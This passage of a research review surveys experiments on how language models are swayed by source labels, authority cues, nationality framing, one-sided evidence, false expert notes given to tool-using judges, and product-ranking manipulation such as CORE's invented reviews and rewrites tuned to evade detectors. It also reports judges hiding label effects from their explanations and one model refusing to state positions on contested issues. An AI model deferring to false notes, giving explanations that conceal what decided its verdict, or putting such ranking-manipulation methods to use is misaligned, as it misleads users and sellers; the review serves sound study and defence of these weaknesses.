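| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

Removing the user direction did little or nothing to stop any of the three models from following a wrong source. The reverse test separated the two directions less clearly, because in OLMo-3.1 removing the source direction reduced agreement with users about as much as removing the user direction did. As a control, Kumar and Chopra also removed a direction for the model's general assistant persona. Removing it had almost no effect on these three models, but in OLMo-2 it reduced deference to sources by 70 points, so they left that model out of the conclusion.

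The source and user directions are surprisingly close to parallel, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, where 1 means identical. Kumar and Chopra suggest, as an interpretation, that most of each direction represents the fact that somebody has endorsed an answer, and a small remainder represents who. A separate test gives this some support. They took the difference between the activations for source and user cues, removed what the two had in common, and added the remainder to the models' activations without altering the prompt. Pushing a source prompt towards the user pattern closed 55% to 61% of the gap in compliance between the two cues. Pushing a user prompt towards the source pattern made the models follow the user more.

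### Three accounts of the mechanism

Mammen and colleagues found their direction by writing correct answers to the same questions in the styles of a professor and a high-school student, without mentioning either, and averaging the difference between the activations. When a prompt said that a physician endorsed a wrong answer, subtracting this direction from the activations brought accuracy back towards its normal level. The models therefore seem to represent an expert's writing style and an expert's title in related ways. On both this account and Kumar and Chopra's, one direction fitted across many questions can weaken deference in general.

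Joswin and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. For each question, they calculated how a physician's hint shifted the model's activations. Adding that shift to the same question without the hint reproduced 63% to 82% of the flips. Adding the average shift over all questions reproduced at most 7%, no better than a random direction. They infer that a model's response to authority depends on the content of each question, and that simple corrections based on one direction will not work.

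Differences in the experiments may explain part of this conflict. Joswin and colleagues used questions with four options, and an average shift does not specify which of the three wrong options the physician would have named. Kumar and Chopra used questions with two options, so any push away from the right answer leads to the wrong one. The number of options cannot be the full explanation, because Joswin and colleagues also tried an average shift on prompts that already contained a student's hint, and the effect was again negligible. Joswin and colleagues changed only the layer where the hinted answer overtakes the correct one, while Kumar and Chopra searched several layers and strengths for the largest effect. Even with this search, Kumar and Chopra found no direction that reliably controlled Gemma-4, which follows sources readily.

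The accounts also differ on what happens to the correct answer. Joswin and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify the correct option from a model's activations on prompts without a hint. On questions where Gemma-2-9B switched to the physician's answer, the classifiers' accuracy fell from over 90% to about 5%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Joswin and colleagues conclude that the hint erases the model's knowledge. But on these questions the correct option was also the one the model would have given without the hint, so the classifiers may have learned to predict the model's reply. They would then fail whenever that reply changed, even if the knowledge was still there.

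One of their examples fits this second reading better. The question asked how a diabetic patient's urine would change after three days without insulin. Gemma-2-9B worked out, with or without the hint, that both the pH and the bicarbonate would be low, but after the physician's hint it chose the option with high bicarbonate. In another example, Qwen3-8B changed the facts to suit the hint. It had correctly linked a newborn's caramel-smelling nappies to maple syrup urine disease, but when a physician endorsed the treatment for a different illness, it claimed that the smell pointed to that illness.

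### Direction removal as a defence

If a direction makes a model follow false sources, removing it permanently might protect the model. Kumar and Chopra tried this with a direction fitted to both correct and wrong endorsements from sources in general. On trivia prompts where the source endorsed a wrong answer, the share of wrong answers fell from 42.7% to 5.2% in Qwen3.5, from 82.8% to 53.3% in OLMo-2, from 83.4% to 64.0% in OLMo-3.1 and from 59.9% to 44.0% in GPT-OSS. It barely changed in Gemma-4. Removing the same directions also worked in the other four models on questions about everyday physical tasks, which were not used to fit them.

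The method seems to do more than an ordinary correction for sycophancy. Kumar and Chopra tested a standard correction, tuned separately for each model, and it reduced deference to wrong sources by 3 to 17 points. They scored that test differently, so the figures are not directly comparable.

To see whether the removal damaged the models' general ability, Kumar and Chopra gave them 300 difficult academic questions and 200 school mathematics problems. The average changes ranged from a loss of 4.0 points to a gain of 0.5, and none was distinguishable from zero. But with so few questions, they could not rule out losses of 6 to 14 points, depending on the model.

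Some of the apparent recoveries are also doubtful. In one, OLMo-3.1 wrote that Barack Obama was born in 1959, then gave the correct year, 1961, in a separate answer field. The scoring software counted this as correct, although a reader would see both years.

The more serious gap is that Kumar and Chopra did not test whether the altered models could still learn from a correct source. Qwen3.5 got 25.1% of trivia questions wrong with no note, so a version that simply ignored the note should do about as badly. The altered version's 5.2% error rate could mean that it had begun to reject whatever answer the note named, which always gives the right answer when there are two options and the note is wrong. It could also mean that the model already knew the answers to most of the questions in this test. A run with correct notes would distinguish the two. For now, the method can make some open models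 follow fewer false notes, but nobody has shown that it makes them better judges of sources. It also requires access to a model's activations, which people who use GPT-5.4 or Grok through a developer's servers don't have.

### Statements by "a person from China"

An author's nationality is much weaker evidence than a title of whether an argument is sound. *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* (Germani and Spitale, *Science Advances*, November 2025) tested the effect of nationality on four models, all since superseded: OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and a model from the French company Mistral. Each model wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 contested topics, such as vaccination mandates, media freedom and the sovereignty of Taiwan. All four models then rated how far they agreed with each of the 4,800 statements under ten conditions, giving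 192,000 assessments. The blind condition named no author. The other nine attributed the statement to "a person", a person from China, France or the United States, an unnamed language model, or one of the four models by name.

In the blind condition, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of a language model that wrote statements with one that rated them. The statements tended to be moderate, so these results are weak evidence of how the four models would rate more extreme views. Because agreement was already so high, the scores could fall much further than they could rise.

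The preprint *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* reports that agreement fell in all four models when the author was described as "a person from China". The largest average fall was 6.18 percentage points, in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model. On international politics, agreement fell by 24.43 points in DeepSeek Reasoner, 14.22 in Grok 2 and 2.64 in o3-mini. Mistral's fall of 4.51 points was not statistically significant.

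These averages hide large differences between topics. DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement fell by 23.19 points on the war in Ukraine but rose by 1.17 on the war in Gaza, and the environmental topics showed no visible bias against Chinese authors. Its agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the statement came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China". The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a press release about the study, reports a drop of "up to 75 percent" on topics of this kind, about three times DeepSeek Reasoner's average fall on international politics.

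Germani and Spitale argue that the models assume a person shares their government's position and mark a statement down when it doesn't fit. This explains the results better than hostility towards Chinese people does. In two cases, a model rated how typical a statement was of its supposed author instead of rating the argument. DeepSeek Reasoner's written explanation for the 0% rating was that the statement conflicted with the One-China principle, which a Chinese author should support. Grok 2 gave a statement in favour of universal public healthcare 95% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from the USA", on the grounds that the proposal did not match the American system.

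The models also gave slightly lower ratings to statements attributed to a language model. In the university's release, Spitale describes this as "a built-in distrust of machine-generated content", but the effect is tiny. Compared with the blind condition, agreement fell by 0.85 points in Mistral, 0.53 in DeepSeek Reasoner and 0.34 in Grok 2, while in o3-mini it rose by 0.6. Three of the models also gave slightly lower ratings when the author was "a person", so some of the fall came from naming any author.

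### Explanations that leave out the label

A label can matter more when a model has to choose between two texts. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had two older models, GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash, choose the better of two answers to questions from a Reddit forum, or the better of two short stories. The prompt stated who had written each text. The researchers swapped these attributions, leaving the texts and their order unchanged, and measured how often the model picked the first text under each arrangement.

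When the first forum answer was labelled as coming from "a human expert in the field" and the second as coming from an unknown source, GPT-4o picked the first 62% of the time. With the labels swapped, it picked the first 44% of the time, a shift of 18 points. When the labels were a human and an unknown source, the shift was 7 points. Marioriyad and colleagues rank the labels in the order expert, human, language model, unknown. But they tested the "expert" label only with GPT-4o and only on the forum answers, and they never compared it directly with "human". Each condition had only 100 pairs of texts, so shifts of a few points could be chance. The largest effect of authorship is less likely to be chance. Gemini-2.5-Flash picked the first story 83% of the time when it was labelled as written by a human and the second as written by a language model, and 61% with the labels swapped.

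The judges also had to explain each choice briefly. No explanation from either model in any condition mentioned the labels; the judges wrote about clarity, fluency and completeness instead. The prompt asked why the chosen response was better, which encourages comments about its content, so the omission doesn't prove that the label decided any particular case. But the swaps show that labels decided some cases, and nobody could have identified those cases from the explanations.

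### How much of the shift is error?

Some flips are a reasonable response to a source that is usually right. Two calculations from Kumar and Chopra's figures give a rough idea of how much of the deference was excessive.

Some of the correct answers a model abandoned may have been lucky guesses, which it had good reason to abandon. If a model guesses at random between the two options whenever it doesn't know the answer, it makes about as many lucky guesses as mistakes. On that assumption, lucky guesses would be about 10% of Grok-4.20's correct answers. Even if it abandoned all of them, it must also have abandoned about 86% of the answers it knew. The equivalent figure for GPT-5.4 is about 39%. For Qwen3.5, lucky guesses would be a third of the correct answers and could account for three quarters of those it abandoned.

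The second question is how reliable the notes would have to be for deference to improve accuracy. Grok-4.20 answered 90.6% of the questions correctly without a note and 11.1% with a wrong one. If it always answered correctly when the note was correct, deference would raise its overall accuracy only if at least 89% of the notes were right. The threshold is about 84% for GPT-5.4, 85% for Gemma-4 and only about 50% for Qwen3.5. All of these thresholds would be higher if correct notes did not always lead to correct answers.

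A well-kept database might meet a threshold of 89%, but a web page that contains the word "verified" might not. An assistant that can't tell the two apart has no basis for deferring so strongly, especially on something as simple as the colours of a flag. By the same standard, Gemini-3.1-Pro was right to resist. It answered 97% of the questions correctly on its own, so only an almost perfect source could have done better.

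By the same calculation, the physician's influence looks much more reasonable. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B answered 54.3% of the medical questions correctly on its own, 92.4% after a physician endorsed the correct answer and 18.7% after a physician endorsed a wrong one. Its accuracy would therefore improve if the physicians were right more than 48% of the time. A real physician would probably manage that on a medical exam, but the model cannot confirm that the physician exists, which is also the danger with an analyst's rating of a company.

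Nationality is a simpler case because it does not make an argument about Taiwan or healthcare better or worse. It should not change a model's rating of the argument, so practically the whole shift is error. Hiding the author's nationality here would remove no useful information, unlike hiding a physician's title.

The labels in *The Silent Judge* fall in between. There is some reason for a judge model to trust an expert on a forum answer, because it can't check every fact. That reason doesn't apply to a short story, which the model can read in full. But the preference for human over machine authorship was larger for stories than for forum answers, at 16 points against 4 in GPT-4o and 22 against 6 in Gemini-2.5-Flash. Dates had a larger effect on forum answers. When Marioriyad and colleagues labelled one text as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, GPT-4o's choices shifted towards the newer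 text by 30 points for forum answers and 16 for stories. Factual answers go out of date and stories mostly don't, so some of the effect on forum answers may be justified, but the shift for stories is much harder to defend.

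## Experiments that change which evidence the model sees

Someone who can influence which documents an assistant reads may not need an expert's name to get a favourable verdict. Researchers test this by keeping the question neutral and changing the evidence in the context. An early experiment, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024), compared pairs of texts on factual questions. According to Triedman and Shmatikov, it found that relevance to the topic contributed most to a text's persuasiveness. Triedman and Shmatikov object that the wording of questions such as "Does yoga help increase height?", which the experiment used, can itself push a model towards an answer. *Biais de confirmation, de cadrage et de position dans les LLMs* (Ermakova, Firsov and Kamps, 2026) supports this objection, reporting that open models from five families tended to reinforce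 the premises in users' questions.

Triedman and Shmatikov therefore made the questions in their test as neutral as they could. They took 107 disputed issues from ProCon, an Encyclopaedia Britannica website about American public debates, along with about a thousand arguments written by people. A language model rewrote each question as a choice between two positions, and the tested models had to pick one. For example, "Is a vegetarian diet better for us and society?" became a choice between "a vegetarian diet is beneficial" and "a vegetarian diet is not beneficial". Each issue had six wordings, three of which reversed the order of the positions. The researchers asked each wording 15 times, for a total of 90 answers for each set of arguments.

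In the four conditions, the models saw no arguments, balanced arguments, a three-to-one majority for one side, or arguments from one side only. The researchers shuffled the arguments because a text's position in the prompt can lead a model to favour it. Five models took the whole test: Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Opus 4 and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Two GPT-4o models and two Grok 3 models answered questions on only ten issues, on which the first five disagreed strongly. Newer models have since replaced all nine.

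### The open-mindedness score

Triedman and Shmatikov calculate a score for each issue and average the results for each model. The formula is

score = 100 × (sum of w × |p − p₀|) / 9

where p₀ is the share of answers in favour with no arguments in the context, p is the share in a given condition, and w is the weight of that condition. The weight is 3 for balanced arguments, 2 for a three-to-one majority and 1 for one side alone, so a reversal counts for more when the arguments are less lopsided. The sum includes only conditions in which the majority answer changed. In their example, 67% of a model's answers start out in favour, and three arguments against with one in favour cut this to 14%. That condition adds 2 × 0.53 = 1.06 to the sum, or about 12 points to the score.

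The maximum score is 100, but no sensible model would reach it, because it would have to start fully in favour and then oppose the position in every condition, even after reading only arguments in favour. A model that starts fully in favour, follows the side with more arguments and keeps its view when the arguments are balanced would score 33. The score also misses large shifts that don't change the majority answer, so a fall in support from 95% to 55% scores zero.

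### How far the arguments moved the answers

Many models had a strong position before they read anything. In 38.6% of the 575 combinations of model and issue, at least 95% of the answers supported the same side. On 21 issues, all five fully tested models gave the same answer nearly every time. For example, all five always answered that AI benefits society. On 12 other issues, the most and least favourable models differed by more than 80 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B always answered that the American penny should be kept, while Claude Opus 4 almost never did.

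Some of these starting positions may come from the wording, despite the effort to keep it neutral. Average support for medical marijuana across the five models was 83.3%, or five sixths, and the same fraction appears on several other issues. The test would produce this result if the models always gave one answer to five of the wordings and the opposite answer to the sixth, so one wording may have been slanted or mislabelled.

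The arguments generally moved answers in the expected direction. Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues, but it favoured removal every time when given only arguments for it and opposed removal 97% of the time when given only arguments against. Average scores on the full test ranged from 5.2 for Llama 3.1 405B to 7.1 for Claude Opus 4. On the ten divisive issues, they ranged from 5.7 for Grok 3 mini to 10.6 for Grok 3, whose score was 39% above the median. The scores are low on a scale of 100 partly because they are averages that include many issues on which a model never changed sides. In addition, a model whose answers closely followed the arguments would score only about 33, even on an issue where it started with a firm view.

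A single opposing argument could undo most of the effect of a one-sided selection of arguments. After reading only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, Llama 3.1 405B opposed the law every time. When Triedman and Shmatikov added one argument in favour, the model opposed it only 6.7% of the time, although most of the arguments were still against it. Simply counting arguments would not have produced such a large shift. The model may have favoured the law to begin with and needed only one argument to return to that view. For eight of the nine models, a single argument shifted the answers by more than 50 points on at least one issue.

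Some arguments appeared to backfire. One-sided arguments against a ban on TikTok increased Llama 3.1 8B's support for the ban by 12.2 points. Most of the other reversals were tiny. Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers shifted against the arguments on 13 issues, but by an average of 1.1 points, or one answer out of 90, which could easily be due to chance.

Claude Opus 4 had 26 such reversals, and its refusals probably explain many of them. When asked for a position with no arguments in the context, it refused 83% of the time on gun control and 38% of the time on legal abortion. It refused more than 30% of the time on 19 issues, while the other models hardly ever refused. Once the context contained any arguments, even balanced ones, Opus 4 almost never refused. If it stops refusing and starts choosing sides, support for both positions can rise, including the one that the arguments oppose. The score may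 also count the end of a refusal as a change of stance, which would inflate Opus 4's result. On the ten divisive issues, which exclude those it mostly refused to discuss, Opus 4 was close to the median.

These refusals offer little protection in ordinary use, because an assistant that searches the web before answering a question about gun control will nearly always have some arguments in its context.

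An argument that worked on one model also tended to work on others. The median correlation was 0.72 between models from the same developer and 0.51 between models from different developers, although Gemini 2.0 Flash responded to different arguments than the rest. Someone preparing persuasive material could therefore test it on one assistant and expect some effect on most of the others.

### Openness and vulnerability

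Triedman and Shmatikov say no score on their scale is right or wrong. Users may see a change in the model's answer as welcome or as a fault, depending on whether they agree with the arguments. They also say the score fundamentally measures susceptibility to manipulation.

The experiment can't separate openness from vulnerability because it gave the models no information about how the arguments were chosen. As with the laptop maker's five favourable tests, the right response to a one-sided set depends on whether the other side had no arguments or somebody left them out. Giving a model the same arguments with different explanations of how they were chosen would show whether it makes this distinction.

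The models had to choose a side in this test, so a slight change in a model's leaning could switch most of its answers. An assistant free to describe both positions might change much less. Triedman and Shmatikov conclude that an authoritative source can easily sway a model, but they did not test the same arguments from an obscure source, so the content alone may have produced the shifts.

Anchoring experiments provide a cleaner test of vulnerability by showing the model a number unrelated to the quantity it must estimate. Any shift towards that number is error, because the model has no good reason to respond to it. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) found this effect in most of its tests on six open models, though the size of the effect varied greatly between models. *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* (Owusu and Feldman, 2026) found that Llama and Qwen models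 were harder to anchor when they were more confident, whether or not they were correct. Resistance to an irrelevant number is therefore weak evidence that a model knows the answer. Irrelevant details about a suspect can likewise distort a model's conclusions in a criminal case.

### Slanted searches that barely changed verdicts

Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, found surprisingly stable verdicts when they tested HerO, a fact-checking system made from openly available language models. HerO first has a model write imaginary fact-checking articles about a claim, then searches a store of real text for sentences similar to those articles. A model then writes questions that the retrieved sentences answer, and labels the claim as supported, refuted, lacking enough evidence or subject to conflicting evidence.

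Bakke and Heggelund slanted the first step by asking Llama 3.1 8B to write supporting, refuting and balanced articles about each of 500 claims. One claim was that the actor Sean Connery had written to Steve Jobs, refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. The searches based on these articles returned noticeably different evidence. Of the documents found by either the supporting or the refuting search, 42% were found by both. If the two searches returned equal numbers of documents, about 59% of each search's results also appeared in the other's.

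The verdicts changed far less. Compared with the ordinary system, the supporting articles raised the share of claims labelled "supported" by 4 percentage points and lowered the share labelled "refuted" by the same amount. The refuting articles changed no category's share by more than 0.8 points. However, these are net figures, and changes to individual claims can cancel out. One false claim about a politician received three different verdicts across the four versions of the system. The system's benchmark score also fell from 0.518 to 0.480 with the supporting articles, which suggests that the slant made its performance somewhat worse.

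The slant towards support was also weaker than intended because the model sometimes refused to write the articles, such as one supporting the claim that 5G causes COVID-19. It refused at least once for 94 of the 500 claims in the supporting condition, and for no more than five in any other condition.

These verdicts were much steadier than the opinions in Triedman and Shmatikov's test, but the choice of model can't explain the difference, since both experiments included Llama 3.1 8B. The "not enough evidence" option doesn't explain it either, because the model gave that label to only 2.4% of claims when it had documents, compared with 47% when it had none.

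The type of question probably matters more. Whether Connery wrote a letter is a factual question, and searches with opposite slants can turn up the same decisive evidence. Arguments about school uniforms rarely settle the question. The two experiments also changed different things. Bakke and Heggelund slanted the search but didn't change the documents, which were sentences from fact-checking sites, so evidence against a false claim was still there to find. Triedman and Shmatikov controlled the documents and could remove one side completely.

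The documents clearly affected HerO's verdicts, which matched the model's answers from memory on only 31% of claims. The result is therefore reassuring about biased queries sent to a good collection, at least for this small model, but not about searches whose results are full of propaganda.

### When both sides are in the context

A model given all the evidence can still produce a one-sided answer if it reports only part of it. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave models the evidence that human annotators had collected for 150 claims labelled "conflicting" in the same fact-checking dataset that HerO used. Each claim had evidence both for and against it. The models judged each claim and could answer "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" or "not enough information".

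One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about prolonged N-95 use by patients with lung disease. A panel of three older models labelled the claim "refutes" with an average confidence of 96%.

Xu first used a prompt that strongly encouraged the "conflicting" label. It listed when to use it, told the judges not to reduce a mixed case to one side, and gave three worked examples. He then repeated the test with only a brief description of each label. The table shows how often four newer models nevertheless chose "supports" or "refutes".

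| Judge | With detailed instructions | With brief descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 63.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 64.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 63.1% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 59.3% |

With brief descriptions, which are closer to what a business might write without thinking about the problem, all four judges took a side on about six in ten conflicting claims. The detailed instructions helped a lot, without making the judges more often label clear cases as conflicting.

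Xu also tested whether the judges had failed to detect the conflict. In a new conversation, he gave them the same claim and evidence and asked only whether some of the evidence supported the claim and some refuted it, with a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra identified both sides in 29 of the 44 cases where it had earlier chosen one, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. The other two judges failed a check of whether their answers to this follow-up question were reliable. Because the question drew attention to the conflict, the results don't prove that the first two judges had detected it when they gave their verdicts.

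A stricter test had each judge list the evidence on both sides before giving a verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra still took a side on 27 claims, and for 18 of them its own list contained opposing evidence. Listing the evidence reduced its one-sided verdicts from 29% to 18%, but also raised the share of clear cases it called conflicting from 9% to 20%. Much of this judge's apparent gain came from using the "conflicting" label more freely.

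The judges also sometimes gave a definite verdict on claims that the dataset labels as not having enough evidence. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 20% of the time and gpt-oss-120b 29% of the time. Xu mentions but does not test one possible explanation, that training rewards a confident guess more than an admission of uncertainty. A user who reads only the verdict would not know that the assistant had evidence pointing the other way.

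The main doubt concerns the dataset's labels. When two people independently reviewed 20 of the claims, one thought three should remain labeled conflicting, and the other chose two different ones. Some of the judges' "errors" may therefore be defensible decisions that one side's evidence was stronger. Xu treats the rates as disagreement with the dataset and does not claim that people would confirm every case.

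### Models that gather their own evidence

An assistant that can open a database or run a program can gather its own evidence instead of relying on what it is given. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested whether this ability protects a model from being swayed by a false statement about what it will find. Language models judged whether an AI agent had completed tasks such as moving files, repairing software and researching questions on the web. The judges could use tools to inspect the results.

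For each task, the judge gave three verdicts without outside opinion, and the researchers took the majority. They then repeated the process with a note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work. The expert's supposed finding always contradicted the judge's original verdict, so it was true only when the judge had been wrong. Automatic checks supplied the correct answers.

| Judge | Correct verdicts reversed | Accuracy without notes | Accuracy with false notes only | Accuracy with true and false notes |
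|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38% | 76.3% | 47.0% | 62.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28% | 70.5% | 50.5% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24% | 72.1% | 54.9% | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 74.7% | 66.8% | 75.1% |

A judge's accuracy without notes was a poor predictor of its accuracy with false ones. Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without notes but the least accurate when given false notes. Sonnet 4.6 changed its verdict much less often, and true notes corrected about as many of its mistakes as false notes caused.

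In the web research tasks, which most resemble what an assistant does for its users, false notes reversed 6% to 36% of correct verdicts, depending on the judge. In one case, an agent listing musical instruments in New York's Metropolitan Museum of Art called one a "huqin", while the museum called it an "erhu". The judge found that the erhu belongs to the huqin family, and without a note it accepted the answer in two of three attempts. With a note saying that the work was incomplete, it found the same fact but rejected the answer all three times.

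Both readings of that case can be defended, but some of the judge's other verdicts are much harder to justify. In one task, an agent had to move 200 customer records into a database. The judge counted all 200 and confirmed that the details were right, but still failed the agent, writing, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."

Brown and colleagues used three models, including Opus 4.7 itself, to classify the reasons for the reversals. They attributed 75% of Opus 4.7's reversals and 67% of Sonnet 4.6's to the judge reaching the right conclusion and then abandoning it. The two open models more often stopped searching too soon or invented a reason to agree with the note.

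More checking did not reliably help. The Claude judges reversed their correct verdicts more often when they took more steps, although the correlation was weak, at about 0.2. This may be because harder tasks require more steps and leave more room for doubt. The open models showed a weak correlation in the opposite direction.

Brown and colleagues suggest that judges are harder to mislead when results are easy to verify, as in software repairs with tests that the judge can run. The evidence is mixed. On the repair tasks, false notes reversed 3% of Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts but 37% of Opus 4.7's. Sonnet 4.6 had produced the repairs it was judging, so its verdicts may have been biased towards them.

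The content of the note mattered as well as its supposed author. In a separate test on Sonnet 4.6, the judge looked for specific kinds of error in failed work. It reported far more of them when a note stated that the errors were there than when a note asked it to check for them. In the main test, the judges reversed 8% of their correct verdicts even when the note was weak, with a reviewer admitting to having only skimmed the work but thinking it might be incomplete (or, in other cases, complete). Some of those reversals could be ordinary variation between runs, which taking a majority of three reduces but doesn't eliminate.

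These comparisons show how a note affects a judge with tools. They don't measure how much worse the same judge would do without tools, so checking may still offer some protection. That protection clearly isn't enough, since a judge can find decisive evidence and then rule against it. Warning the judge about earlier opinions reduces the harm from false notes, but also the benefit from true ones. When Brown and colleagues added one line warning Sonnet 4.6 that earlier reviews might be unreliable, the share of correct verdicts that false notes reversed fell from 18% to 5%, and the share of mistakes that true notes corrected fell from 30% to 12%.

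## Product recommendations in simulated shops

In an online shop, sellers write much of the evidence an assistant reads. Researchers usually study their influence by giving a language model a shopper's request and about ten product listings to rank. They then rewrite one listing, leave the others unchanged, and ask for the ranking again to see how many places the rewritten product gains or loses.

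Generative engine optimization (GEO) means writing or spreading web content so that AI assistants cite or recommend it. *E-GEO* (Bagga, Farias and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a 2024 paper by Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues, who tested hand-written rules for rewriting web pages. Aggarwal's team scored a page's visibility by combining word count, the position of its citation and quality ratings from GPT-3.5. That score is hard to translate into sales, but a product's place in a list is easier to interpret because shoppers click on and buy higher-ranked products more often.

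### From last place to first

*Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its method, CORE, with a shopper who asks an assistant for a good camera. The assistant ranks a Hello Kitty camera last. After the researchers add text to that camera's listing, the assistant ranks it first, although none of the products have changed.

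The added text is a meaningless string of characters, reasoning that a shopper might follow to choose the product, or an invented customer's account of buying it and comparing it with alternatives. For the reasoning and the invented review, a language model writes a draft, checks how the assistant ranks the products, and revises the draft until the result is close to the target ranking.

Jin and colleagues tested CORE on 200 products in each of 15 categories, with ten Amazon search results for each product. The assistants were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok-3, all since replaced. The promoted product always started last in the list, and without added text it never reached the top five. The most effective form of text moved it into the top five in 91.4% of attempts, the top three in 86.6% and first place in 80.3%. Meaningless strings put it first only about a third of the time in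 categories such as toys and pet supplies.

A real seller would probably do much worse than 80.3%. CORE's drafting model is given the shopper's question and the competing products, and it can test its text repeatedly on the target assistant. A seller rarely knows what a future shopper will ask or which rivals will appear. The promoted products also started in last place, which left the most room to climb, especially as these assistants largely kept the order in which the products arrived. But the invented reviews are almost certainly manipulation, because they report purchases that never happened.

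### Rewrites that keep to the facts

Bagga and colleagues tested conditions closer to an ordinary seller's. They adapted 13,746 shopping requests from a Reddit forum about durable goods and matched each with ten Amazon listings. For 2,000 of the requests, they had a model rewrite one randomly chosen listing. The model had to keep to the facts and could not see the request. Five models then ranked the products: Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models have since overtaken all five.

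Asking GPT-5 or Claude in one sentence to rewrite a listing so that it ranked higher moved it up just over half a place on average across the five ranking models, far less than CORE did. GPT-4o-mini's rewrites moved listings down about a third of a place.

Bagga and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 rewrite the listings in 15 styles. Advertising language lowered a product's rank by 1.2 to 2.3 places, depending on the ranking model. A confident, authoritative tone lowered it by 1.4 places with GPT-5 but by almost nothing with Llama 4. Only four styles did better than GPT-4.1's rewrites from the one-sentence request: imitating a language model's formatting, adding frequently asked questions, stressing advantages over rivals, and using headings and bullet points. The best of these gained only 0.14 places on average.

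An automated search for better rewriting instructions, starting from each of the 15 styles, produced much the same advice every time: match the wording to what buyers are likely to want, include relevant keywords, make the text easy to scan and preserve the facts. The search fixed the worst styles, but the best of the new instructions gained only 0.11 places with GPT-5 and 0.67 with Llama 4.

A gain in rank doesn't prove that the assistant was manipulated or that the buyer benefited. A clearer listing can help the buyer. One shopper in the dataset wants a toaster that won't ruin the toast or throw it on the floor. If a listing buries the one feature that prevents this, moving that feature to the top helps the assistant find a suitable product. But when one product rises, others fall, and a well-described toaster may overtake a better one whose maker writes badly. Bagga and colleagues did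 not measure whether buyers would be happier with the new rankings.

The researchers tested whether the models noticed misleading listings. The ranking prompt told the models to demote manipulative descriptions and name any questionable products. The researchers tried 14 kinds of deliberate manipulation, including fake awards, invented testimonials and hidden instructions. Listings that the models flagged more often generally ranked worse. GPT-5 and Claude flagged most of the attacks, while the other three models flagged fewer. All five models flagged every listing stuffed with superlatives, and GPT-5 moved these down by an average of 4.1 places.

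When an automated search looked for ways to rank well without being flagged, its new instructions asked for a neutral tone and no exaggeration, and the superlatives disappeared. The models then flagged fewer than 8% of the listings, and GPT-5 moved them up by half a place. This evidence supports only the claim that obvious hype doesn't help. Bagga and colleagues conclude more broadly that, with this warning in the prompt, rank gains come from better content, not manipulation. But a model that has only the listing can spot suspicious wording without being able to tell whether a calmly worded claim is true.

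### Fifteen methods under the same conditions

In *GEO-BENCH*, Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 15 ways of promoting a product. They applied each method to as many as 729 products and other items, always with the same ranking prompt. To reduce the effect of list order, they shuffled each list ten times and used the median rank. The main ranking model was Llama-3.1-8B, which is small and old.

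The table shows some of the methods, with the average gain scaled to a list of ten. The model judge looks for text meant to influence a ranking system rather than inform a buyer, and the keyword filter looks for promotional wording such as "top choice". Each also flagged about 6% of the original descriptions.

| Method | Places gained | Moved to first place | Flagged by model judge | Flagged by keyword filter |
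|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated trial and error, text by Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 24% | 60% | 44% |
| Repeated trial and error, text by Qwen2.5-14B | 1.6 | 22% | 22% | 43% |
| Rewrite combining several styles | 1.1 | 22% | 31% | 74% |
| Rewrite with added quotations | 0.9 | 15% | 76% | 40% |
| Rewrite with added statistics | 0.8 | 10% | 74% | 19% |
| Rewrite in an authoritative tone | 0.7 | 9% | 10% | 31% |
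| Sales text written in one attempt | 0.5 | 7% | 15% | 37% |
| StealthRank, tuned on the model's internal weights | 0.3 | 10% | 100% | 54% |

Trial and error did best because it could test each draft on the ranking model, though its lead over the combined rewrite was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Methods that used the model's internal weights did worst, even though they had the most detailed access. The researchers tuned the text from these methods with one prompt and tested it with another, as a seller would have to do with access to the model but not the shop's instructions. GPT-4o-mini was the hardest model to sway, and no method gained more than 0.9 places with it.

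No single filter caught all the manipulated text. A common check measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, because meaningless strings are very unpredictable. In Jin and colleagues' tests, such strings scored 1,000 to 2,000, while ordinary listings scored about 30 and the invented reviews scored close to that. Nimase and colleagues also found that this check caught only the text tuned on internal weights. Combining the model judge with the keyword filter removed more of the edits, but it also flagged 10% of the original descriptions. Edits found by trial and error with Qwen still produced a gain of 0.7 places.

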